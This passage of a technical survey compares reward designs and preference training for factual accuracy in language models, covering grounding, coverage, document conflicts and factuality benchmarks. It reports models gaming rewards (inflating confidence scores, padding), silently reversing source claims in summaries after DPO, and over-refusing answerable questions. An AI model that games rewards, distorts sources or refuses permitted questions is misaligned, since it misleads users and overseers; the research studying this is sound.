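| Ungrounded and thin | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.82 | 0.1 | −1.45 |

The gate discourages both ungrounded answers equally, although one covers four times as much as the other. The sum discourages the one that covers less far more. If no answer in a group is fully grounded, the gate gives every answer zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, while the sum still trains coverage. At untrained Qwen's rate of 21% grounded answers, about 15% of groups of eight would have no grounded answers. The share would be higher in practice because some prompts are much harder than others.

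The drawback is that $G$ does not count errors. One unsupported sentence makes $G$ zero, and further ones cannot lower it. If one of these further sentences covers a point on the checklist, it raises the sum even though it is invented. Replacing $G$ with the share of supported sentences would penalise each error, but it would also bring back the incentive to pad.

Wang and colleagues report that multiplying the scores made the model worse on unfamiliar tasks, but none of their tables includes a run with a multiplied reward. Their evidence against strict grounding comes from rewards that use $G$ alone or add small bonuses to it. The case for adding scores rather than gating them therefore rests mostly on the argument above.

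### A reversal on unfamiliar tasks

The rewards that did best on grounding did worst on the two unfamiliar tasks. Grounding-only training nearly halved Qwen's win rate in creative writing and cut its CL-bench score by over a quarter. Coverage-only training gave Qwen its best results on both. DeepSeek lost even more from the strict grounding rewards. It scored best with the three-part sum that included coverage, narrowly ahead of coverage alone.

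The results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that strict grounding rewards damage behaviour outside the training tasks, but neither test task measures factual error. CL-bench scores answers against a checklist, much as the coverage reward does, and a short story has few facts to ground. A model that has learned to write less will score lower on both, however accurate it has become. The reversal shows that the model still writes less on tasks where brevity has no benefit, but not whether grounding training makes it more or less accurate on unfamiliar factual questions.

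### Comparison with a binary reward

These results seem to contradict the success that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for Binary RAR, which is also an all-or-nothing reward but removed few correct claims from biographies. *Only Say What You Know* directly compares Binary RAR with the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues by training five models with each. Each cell gives $F1@K$, precision and recall, averaged over five benchmarks. The last column shows the paper's own method.

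| Model | Before training | Precision, detail and relevance | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 / 55.1 / 75.0 | 59.9 / 55.5 / 73.4 | 59.7 / 54.9 / 73.2 | 63.2 / 64.1 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 / 60.2 / 79.4 | 65.2 / 60.3 / 78.0 | 65.8 / 62.7 / 76.2 | 69.1 / 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 / 62.7 / 79.9 | 69.2 / 64.9 / 81.1 | 68.5 / 63.8 / 80.7 | 73.1 / 72.5 / 78.8 |
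| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 / 56.4 / 63.2 | 59.5 / 54.4 / 73.5 | 60.1 / 54.6 / 74.8 | 64.4 / 65.3 / 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 / 62.9 / 67.7 | 68.0 / 63.0 / 80.6 | 68.1 / 62.6 / 81.0 | 71.8 / 70.4 / 79.0 |

The two rewards give scores within 0.7 points of each other on every model, and each scores higher on some. On the Llama models, both raise recall by at least ten points and leave precision flat or slightly lower, which is the opposite of what a reward for avoiding false claims should do. The Llama models also needed an extra round of fine-tuning to make them reason before answering, which may account for part of the change.

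As with Binary RAR, *Only Say What You Know* does not reproduce the original results for the three-part reward. It raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.1 points, compared with 23.8 points for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues on the same five benchmarks. *Only Say What You Know* uses GPT-5 to check claims, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used smaller models trained for the purpose. On one benchmark, Factory, the untrained model's precision is 58.9% when scored with GPT-5 and 22.2% when scored with the smaller models. GPT-5 accepts many more claims there, which leaves less room for improvement.

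Several differences in setup could explain why an all-or-nothing reward preserved useful content in one study and removed it in another:

- **What counts as a failure.** Binary RAR penalises only contradictions. $G$ also penalises unsupported sentences, and the easiest way to avoid them is to leave out anything the document doesn't state.
- **Protection against drift.** Chen, Asai and colleagues tuned the drift penalty and stopped training if general skills declined. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for every reward and relied on a penalty for very short answers.
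- **The measure of content.** A count of correct claims stays the same if a model replaces an important fact with a trivial one. A checklist score falls.
- **The task.** Grounding-only training barely changed Qwen's coverage on general long-form questions or on biographies with a source document. Apart from the unexplained fall on biographies without one, Qwen's loss was confined to FACTS Grounding.

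The first difference is probably the most important, since it changes which answers earn the reward. Testing this would require training the same model separately with each definition of failure and scoring the results with the same checklists.

### Leaving out unreliable reasoning

*Only Say What You Know* proposes calibration-aware generation, which uses supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward that the model could exploit. The fine-tuning teaches the model to mark which parts of its reasoning are reliable and to leave the others out of the final answer.

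To make the training data, the team has a model reason about a question and answer it. VERISCORE then checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step is labelled reliable if the share of its claims that are supported is above a threshold, and thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to keep only material from reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing new. The model then learns to produce the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

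Fine-tuning raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points. Recall fell by up to 6.4 points on the Qwen models and rose on the Llama models. In a separate efficiency test on the three Qwen models, answers became 56% to 63% shorter, so most of the deleted text seems to have contributed little to recall. Randomly changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter, which shows that the labels control what the model includes.

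A baseline that trained Qwen3-8B to withhold its whole answer when it was likely to be wrong did much worse. The model's $F1@K$ fell from 65.6 to 30.2, because each refusal also discarded the claims it would have got right.

### Checklists from the model's own knowledge

The checklists in *From Refuse to Richness* come from stronger models, so they can include facts that the model being trained never learned. A lucky guess about such a fact then raises the coverage reward, while leaving it out does not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* by building each checklist from what the model can already say correctly. They sample eight answers from the pretrained model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They put the supported claims on the checklist, leaving out duplicates and trivial ones.

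During training, a checker marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If the counts are $n_c$, $n_x$ and $n_m$, two of the rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_x + n_m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_x}.$$

An answer that gets six of ten checklist items right, contradicts one and omits three has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.86. Neither measure counts claims outside the checklist, so a third reward, $R_{\text{truth}}$, averages the estimated truth of every claim in the answer. The estimates come from a small model trained on the claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted.

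GRPO uses a weighted sum of the three, plus smaller terms for general quality, length and format. With weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and an average truth score of 0.80, the example's reward is 0.76 before the smaller terms are added. Because all the searching happens in advance, calculating rewards takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. Preparing the checklists and the truth model is a one-time step that takes 20 hours.

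The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B's results changed as Li and colleagues varied the weights. Recall and precision are for questions written from Wikipedia articles, with recall measured against a target of 32 supported claims. The win rate compares the model's answers with the pretrained model's on LongFact, another set of long-form questions.

| Weights: recall, precision, truth | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
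|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.512 | 95.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

With no weight on recall, the model's answers contained much less information, as expected from the table at the start of the section. A weight of 1/4 was enough to keep recall slightly above its original level while precision rose by almost 12 points. The very high win rates are less impressive than they look, because the pretrained model had only ten examples in its prompt from which to learn how to answer.

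A fairer test starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. On the same Wikipedia questions, GRPO with a reward for precision alone gave a recall of 0.472 and a precision of 0.647. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 0.616 but lowered precision to 0.568. The checklist method beat simple counting on both measures, with a recall of 0.663 and a precision of 0.597, but the two methods were almost equal on Factory ($F1@64$ of 0.242 for the checklist and 0.247 for counting). These benchmarks also count supported claims, so they may miss how well a checklist keeps the answer on the subject, as it should.

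The method cannot teach a model new facts. An important fact that never appears in the eight samples isn't on the list, so the model isn't penalised for omitting it. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express what it already knows.

### A cost for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, control length without a checklist by charging a fixed cost $\varepsilon$ for each claim:

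$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{T} (z_k - \varepsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if not. A true claim earns $1 - \varepsilon$ and a false one loses $\varepsilon$. A claim with probability $p$ of being true adds $p - \varepsilon$ on average, so it is worth including when $p$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. This is the answering threshold for short questions, applied to one claim at a time. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, as in the main experiments, the model should make the first five of the eight claims about the lighthouse and stop.

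For the short, medium and long answers used earlier to illustrate $F1@K$, each of three costs picks a different winner.

| Answer | True claims | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.6$ | $\varepsilon = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 of 5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 16 of 20 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Long | 18 of 30 | 15.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |

Other rewards also have a threshold for including a claim, but it changes with the answer's precision. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the precision term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues favours adding another claim if its chance of being true is above 0.73. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers this to about 0.65. As training makes answers more precise, the threshold rises, and some claims that were worth including before no longer are. A fixed $\varepsilon$ keeps the threshold constant and easy to interpret. At 0.6, one false claim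 cancels the gain from one and a half true ones.

The formula does not weight claims by importance, so a certain but trivial statement scores 0.4, the same as the answer to the user's main question. Liu and Wang therefore give the whole answer −1 if a judge model finds that its claims aren't relevant enough, can't be checked or don't match the preceding reasoning.

Their model also writes a confidence score next to each claim, and they train confidence and accuracy separately. First, DPO trains the model on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence scores, favouring the one whose scores better match the facts. GRPO then makes the claims more accurate, with the confidence scores excluded from the update. When the team combined both aims in one GRPO reward, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Most claims were true by then, so the model could easily earn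 reward by giving every claim high confidence.

Separate training improved accuracy on FactBench, a set of difficult user questions, only slightly, from 83.9% to 84.4%. But the chance that a true claim got a higher confidence score than a false one rose from 0.62 to 0.67. The scores are still far from reliable, but a user who wants fewer errors can raise the minimum confidence and drop more claims without retraining the model.

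Liu and Wang tested recall on questions with reference lists of facts and found it close to the original model's. Of the penalties they tried, 0.6 gave the best balance between accuracy and recall. A penalty of 1.0, at which even a claim that is certain to be true adds nothing to the reward, made the model too cautious.

The per-claim reward's reported lead over the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is less certain. In biographies, 65.9% of claims were true with the per-claim reward and 47.1% with the three-part reward. Liu and Wang took the 47.1% from the earlier paper, where the untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.9% on the same benchmark. When Liu and Wang tested that model themselves, it scored 45.7%. By each team's own measurements, then, the per-claim reward improved on the untrained model by 20 points and the three-part reward by 21.

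## Supplied documents against the model's own knowledge

When a supplied document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may repeat a falsehood if it follows the document, but it commits a context error if it ignores the document, even if its answer is true.

Suppose a user asks who owns the Skerrow Point lighthouse, and the model learned in training that a charity does. The table shows two cases in which the supplied document names a different owner.

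| Document | True owner | Answer from the document | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated: a 2015 leaflet names the county council, which sold the lighthouse to the charity in 2020 | The charity | World-knowledge error | Context error |
| Updated: a 2026 notice names a hotel company, which bought the lighthouse after the model's training ended | The hotel company | No error | World-knowledge error and context error |

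In both cases the model receives a question and a document that contradicts its memory. A preference pair that favours the document teaches the right behaviour for the notice and the wrong behaviour for the leaflet. A date on the document would help distinguish the two cases. The user's purpose matters too, because a summary of the 2015 leaflet should name the council. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats misleading documents and outdated memory as two settings with opposite aims.

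### Context-DPO

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow the document every time. They first built ConFiQA, a set of 18,000 questions with documents that contradict well-known facts. The facts concern popular entities in Wikidata, a public database, so most models should have learned them. GPT-4 wrote an accurate passage about each fact, and the team replaced the correct name with another of the same type.

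A third of the questions depend on a single fact, which is altered in the document. Another third are multi-hop questions, which require a chain of two to four facts, one of them altered. The remaining third are multi-conflict questions, in which every fact in the chain is altered. One of these asks who is head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In its document, Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The preferred answer is Komšić, with reasoning based on the document, and the rejected answer is Charles III, with reasoning based on the real facts. Both answers follow the same template, so they differ mainly in their facts. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss.

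The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the document, before and after training.

| Model | Single fact | Multi-hop | Multi-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 |

Bi, Huang and colleagues report average relative gains of 35%, 78%, 151% and 280% for the four models. The figure for Llama3-8B matches its gain on multi-hop questions alone, but its average gain over the three tasks is about 99%. Relative gains also make models that started low look better. In percentage points, the average gains range from 18 for Llama2-7B to 45 for Qwen2-7B. For Llama2-7B, a prompt that encouraged use of the document did almost as well as Context-DPO on the two chained tasks (52.0% and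 50.7%), but it fell well short on the other models.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran Context-DPO themselves in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. It improved Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on ConFiQA but lowered their accuracy on FaithEval, a multiple-choice test that also uses counterfactual documents. FaithEval accuracy fell from 52.0% to 37.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 56.1% to 45.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

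Bi, Huang and colleagues tested for side effects on factual knowledge with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, giving the models no document. On the strictest of three measures, accuracy fell by 1.2 points for Llama2-7B and 2.0 for Mistral-7B, and rose slightly for the other two models. They conclude that the training does not harm factual knowledge. But TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, not the facts that the training documents contradicted, so it can't show whether a trained model still gives Moore's nationality correctly. It also doesn't test what the model does with a false document when the user wants the truth. Every training pair rewarded repeating the falsehood, so the model would probably name the council as the lighthouse's present owner.

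### KnowPO

Context-DPO doesn't cover documents that lack the answer. *KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names two opposite errors. "Contextual ignorance" means ignoring a document that answers the question, and "contextual overinclusion" means basing an answer on irrelevant material.

Each training prompt includes four passages, mostly from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0. In a conflicting set, one passage contains an answer that differs from the model's own, which can be the real answer or one that GPT-4 invented. In an irrelevant set, no passage answers the question, although two are on a related topic. The three kinds of pair would look like this for the lighthouse question.

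| Passages | Preferred | Rejected | Error in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One names a hotel company as the owner | The hotel company | The charity, from memory | Ignorance |
| One names a hotel company as the owner, and another mentions a shipping firm | The hotel company | The shipping firm | Overinclusion |
| None names the owner, but one mentions a shipping firm | The charity, from memory | The shipping firm | Overinclusion |

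Ignorance pairs train the model to rely more on the supplied documents, while pairs from irrelevant sets train it to rely on them less. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried ratios between the two from 0.2 to 5. With more ignorance pairs, the model used documents more but was worse at resisting irrelevant ones. They settled on equal numbers of each.

The team also had to balance answer length. The model's own answers tended to be longer than those based on the conflicting passage, so DPO could train the model to favour its memory by favouring longer answers. They rewrote all the answers in a common format and at a similar length. Without this step, Baichuan2-7B followed the conflicting passage 54.5% of the time instead of 80.6%.

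Each cell in the next table gives adherence, then robustness. Adherence is the percentage of answers that match the conflicting passage. Robustness is the percentage that match the model's own earlier answer when all the passages are irrelevant. KAFT is an earlier fine-tuning method. KnowPO starts with supervised fine-tuning, which the table shows separately.

| Model and training | SQuAD 2.0 | RGB | KNOT |
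|---|---|---|---|
| **Baichuan2-7B**, untrained | 43.5 / 9.8 | 65.0 / 24.0 | 26.4 / 7.7 |
| KAFT | 58.8 / 21.4 | 75.0 / 27.0 | 54.5 / 17.9 |
| KnowPO, supervised only | 71.1 / 36.5 | 89.5 / 31.0 | 64.5 / 36.5 |
| KnowPO | 80.6 / 38.8 | 93.5 / 37.0 | 70.0 / 39.7 |
| **Llama2-13B**, untrained | 52.7 / 12.0 | 69.0 / 25.0 | 49.7 / 21.7 |
| KAFT | 65.7 / 34.3 | 73.5 / 29.5 | 62.2 / 24.5 |
| KnowPO, supervised only | 76.0 / 42.9 | 80.0 / 35.0 | 70.3 / 36.2 |
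| KnowPO | 76.1 / 44.6 | 83.5 / 37.5 | 77.0 / 38.3 |

Both scores rose on every dataset, so a model can learn to use relevant passages more and irrelevant ones less at the same time. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. DPO added 0.2 to 9.6 points of adherence and 1.8 to 6.0 points of robustness. After both stages, irrelevant passages still changed more than half of the models' answers.

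Neither score measures whether answers are true, because adherence counts following an invented answer as a success and robustness does the same for repeating a misconception. When the team questioned the trained models without passages, under 5% of their answers matched the conflicting answers. This suggests that the models had not memorised the invented answers, but it doesn't show how many correct answers they kept. KnowPO also tests only whether a passage is relevant, so it would train the model to follow both the 2015 leaflet and the 2026 notice, since each names an owner.

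### Costs to document use

Few studies train for one of the two abilities and then measure both. The largest recorded loss comes from techniques without preference training. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested methods that adjust Llama-2's internal activations or token probabilities during generation so that the model expresses more of what it learned. One of them, TruthX, raised the 7B model's TruthfulQA accuracy from 37.6% to 54.2%, but its accuracy on questions whose prompts supplied altered facts fell from 81.3% to 32.7%. Three other techniques reduced accuracy on the altered-fact questions to 64.9–67.5%, and only one of those improved TruthfulQA accuracy.

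Fine-tuning could also make a model rely more on its memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that training on answers a model already knows has this effect, and adds ConFiQA to its training data to counter it.

General preference training has also made models less faithful to documents that conflict with what they learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. One document in each pair makes a claim that agrees with what models learned, and the other makes a claim that conflicts with it. The gap in the table is the percentage of faithful summaries for agreeing documents minus the percentage for conflicting ones.

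| Model | Gap after supervised fine-tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

On safety-related documents, Tulu-3 70B silently reversed the source's claim in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after it. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as rejected. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap in a controlled run without safety data.

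Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, found a related problem with on-policy distillation, in which a small model generates answers and a larger one supervises them token by token. They asked questions about scientific papers, then changed one fact in each paper so that the answer changed too. Distillation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the edited ones from 44.5% to 39.2%. Among questions the model answered correctly with the original paper, the share on which it kept the old answer after the edit rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. The increase was about 5 points for answers the model had shown little preference for without the paper, and about 20 points for those it had preferred most strongly.

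A test that used only the original papers would have shown an improvement. Xu and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training on both versions of each paper and adding a margin that favours each version's answer over the other's. This gave an accuracy of 51.9% on the originals and 42.7% on the edited papers. A model can't answer correctly for both versions from memory, but it can do so by following every document without question.

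### Costs to closed-book accuracy

There is only weak evidence that training a model to answer from supplied documents lowers its closed-book accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly without a document. Si and colleagues' method, CANOE, uses GRPO to train a model on 10,000 synthetic questions. The model writes a long answer and a short one. The short answer earns a reward if it matches the expected answer. The long answer earns a reward if the model can reach the expected answer using the long answer in place of the document. The total reward is the sum of these two rewards and a format reward.

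CANOE raised FaithEval accuracy from 52.0% to 74.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 56.1% to 70.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Si and colleagues report that closed-book accuracy on a version of the same test held steady, though they give the trained models' results only in a chart. When they replaced the counterfactual training documents with factual ones, Llama's average accuracy on short answers was 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full method and 51.9% before training. So most of the gain didn't depend on rewarding false answers.

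The fullest measurements come from *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), which introduces Knowledgeable-R1. It trains on ConFiQA but, unlike Context-DPO, rewards the true answer even when the document is false. Half of the training documents are correct and half are wrong. The loss is a weighted sum of three objectives:

- **Memory:** answer correctly without the document.
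- **Document:** answer correctly with the document.
- **Fallback:** take the answers generated without the document, and make the correct ones more likely when the document is present.

The fallback objective is needed because a model that reads a false document may never generate the true answer, which leaves GRPO with no correct answer to reinforce. Knowledgeable-R1 pools answers based on the document with answers from memory. If all four document-based answers are wrong and two of four memory answers are right, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The method multiplies the fallback objective's negative advantages by a factor that can drop to 0.01, so that occasional mistakes don't eliminate the fallback.

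The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on multi-hop questions. (Two of the paper's tables seem to mix up the multi-hop and multi-conflict labels, so the labels here follow its main results.)

| Training | No document | Correct document | Wrong document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| GRPO with documents | 32.0% | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 36.2% | 75.1% | 43.9% |

Closed-book accuracy rose under both kinds of training, so using documents better did not reduce the model's own knowledge. The trade-off was between performance with correct documents and performance with wrong ones, and changing the objective weights could shift it. On multi-conflict questions, equal weights gave 75.5% with correct documents and 37.3% with wrong ones. Doubling the weight on the document objective gave 78.0% and 32.7%. GRPO with documents scored 77.4% and 19.7%, both lower than with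 the doubled weight.

Another breakdown of the multi-conflict results roughly matches the two lighthouse cases. When the untrained model's memory was right and the document wrong, as with the leaflet, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 79.6% of questions correctly and GRPO 46.5%. When memory was wrong and the document right, as with the notice, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 69.1% correctly and GRPO 72.2%. On single-fact questions, Knowledgeable-R1 did slightly better than GRPO in both cases.

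How much a model relies on supplied documents depends on the share of wrong documents in its training data. When that share was 1%, 25% and 50%, accuracy on questions with a wrong document was 17.3%, 29.3% and 43.9%, respectively. The paper takes the 1% result, three points above GRPO's, as proof that the model learned to recognise unreliable documents rather than how common they were. The steep rise in accuracy suggests that it partly learned both.

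### One grounding score or a judgement about sources

These methods disagree about which answer is right, so their scores are not interchangeable.

| Method | A false document contradicts the model | No document answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | The document's answer | Not covered |
| KnowPO | The document's answer | The model's own answer |
| Trust-Align | The document's answer | A refusal |
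| Knowledgeable-R1 | The true answer | The true answer |

A simple calculation shows what a combined score would need. Let $d$ be the probability that the document is right and $m$ the probability that the model's own answer is right. Training charges a penalty $c$ for a context error and $w$ for a world-knowledge error. Following the document costs $w(1-d)$ on average, and answering from memory costs $c + w(1-m)$. Following the document is therefore better when

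$$m - d < \frac{c}{w}.$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.9 and $d$ is 0.2 for the 2015 leaflet, a difference of 0.7, while $m$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.95 for the 2026 notice, a difference of −0.85. If $c$ is half of $w$, the model should reject the leaflet and accept the notice. If the two penalties are equal, it should follow both documents. The unified grounding score in *From Refuse to Richness* ignores world knowledge whenever there is a document. This sets $w$ to zero, so following the document is always the better choice.

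One formula can thus cover both lighthouse cases, but only if the model can estimate how reliable each source is. The right penalties also depend on the request. For a summary of the leaflet, $w$ should be zero, but for a question about the present owner, it should be large. The prompt or a classifier has to indicate which kind of request it is. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly concludes that stronger reliance on context helps some tasks and harms others. It adds that a judge model's own knowledge can bias its scores, so the judge may mark down a faithful summary of a false document.

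A model can rightly distrust a document and still not know the correct answer. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested five models without documents on ConflictBank, a set of questions about conflicting facts, and they answered between 39.4% and 61.2% correctly. On the rest, a model that rightly distrusts the document should abstain. Knowledgeable-R1's reward gives zero for both abstentions and wrong answers, so it encourages guessing on these questions.

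A reply that names both owners and points out the conflict avoids choosing between the document and the model's own knowledge, but whether training can produce such a reply depends on the grader. Zahraei and colleagues count a faithful summary with a clearly separate disclaimer as faithful. ConFiQA's main score excludes any response that also contains the original fact, so the reply would count as a failure.

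## Whether the gains hold across domains and tests

When Si and colleagues reran Context-DPO, the models improved on one test with counterfactual documents and got worse on another such test. Results can differ even more between less similar tests. A claim that a method improves factuality therefore needs results on at least four kinds of task: short questions answered from memory, long answers, answers based on a supplied document, and questions from specialist fields such as medicine and law.

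### What the main benchmarks measure

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) and Kaggle, a machine-learning competition platform, released the FACTS Benchmark Suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its four parts: Parametric (short questions answered from memory), Search (questions that need a web search), Grounding (long answers based on a document) and Multimodal (questions about an image). The suite does not test long answers written from memory, which researchers often evaluate with a claim-counting score such as VERISCORE. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* contains factual questions in six specialist fields, including health, law and software engineering.

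| Task | Benchmark | What counts as success | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | FACTS Parametric | The answer matches a known name, date or number | Whether an abstention was justified |
| Long answers | VERISCORE | Web search results support the claim | Omissions, and claims that have nothing to do with the question |
| Supplied documents | FACTS Grounding | The document supports every claim, and the answer addresses the request | Partial omissions, and falsehoods in the document |
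| Specialist fields | AA-Omniscience | The answer is correct | Whether an abstention was justified, and errors that arise only in longer work |

None of these benchmarks checks citations.

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions on subjects that many people look up, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the facts were probably in a model's training data. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. The main score is the share of correct answers, so guessing never lowers it, but the suite also reports how often each model abstains. The "wrong" column in the table covers all responses that were neither correct nor abstentions, including any that the grader could not decide on.

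| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% |

o3 scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on the main measure, but its rate of wrong answers is also ten points higher. GPT-5 is the better choice for anyone whose answering threshold is above about 0.11.

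An abstention rate doesn't show how many abstentions were unnecessary. Bang and colleagues' HalluLens measures this. Nahar and colleagues cite its result for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which had the lowest hallucination rate on one task when it answered but refused 57% of the answerable questions. Errors in the questions are another problem. Google DeepMind's SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA, addresses wrong labels, skewed topics and duplicate questions.

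FACTS Grounding supplies documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, fail an answer if even one claim lacks support. They also fail evasive answers. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded but scores zero. This rule prevents models from scoring well with answers this vague, though an answer that gives two of five reasons could still pass. The documents can satisfy every request, so the test doesn't measure whether models abstain when they should. The judges are also unreliable at finding ungrounded answers. On 320 human-rated answers, their F1 scores for identifying ungrounded ones were 46% and 50%.

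The multimodal part comes closest to measuring omissions and false claims separately. Human annotators listed the essential facts for each question, and a judge model checks whether the answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in more answers than Gemini 3 Pro (64.7% against 57.3%) but covered the essential facts in fewer (59.9% against 68.4%). The two measures still overlap. One question asks what a pictured locomotive is and when it was introduced, and an answer with the wrong year contradicts the list and also misses an item on it. The coverage test is also lenient, since an answer passes if it contains about half of the essential facts.

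The overall FACTS score is the average of its four parts, so it can rise even when one of them falls. It rose from 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy on questions answered from memory rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, but accuracy on supplied documents fell from 74.2% to 69.0%.

### Errors and abstentions in current models

AA-Omniscience scores a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, the same values as TruthRL's reward. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

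Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11%, together with its net score, implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1's figures imply 68% correct and 22% wrong. On these numbers, Gemini 4 Carbon is preferable for thresholds above about 0.35, and Claude Fable 5.1 for lower thresholds, which tolerate more mistakes.

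The hallucination rate is misleading by itself because a model can lower it by abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was below the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the previous version of the benchmark, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Accuracy is also misleading by itself because it doesn't penalise wrong answers. In an earlier 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57%, but third for net score, with 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly.

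Professional work needs longer answers, in which both invented and missing details matter. HealthBench, from OpenAI, grades 5,000 health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. These criteria are good at catching missing advice, but they catch an invented detail only if one of them covers it. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test with 120 legal tasks, addresses this by checking each document a model produces against the source material. Work that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This is the same kind of gate as multiplying grounding by coverage. The medical results for KARL and those from Jha and colleagues come from short questions, so they cannot show how to balance invented findings against missing ones in a clinical summary.

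### Transfer from biographies to other tasks

Mask-DPO's gains carried over from general questions to biographies. Earlier tests of transfer in the other direction gave much weaker results. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FActScore. They used DPO and four related algorithms, then tested the models on new biographies and three unfamiliar tasks:

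- **FAVA:** open-ended requests for information, scored by precision.
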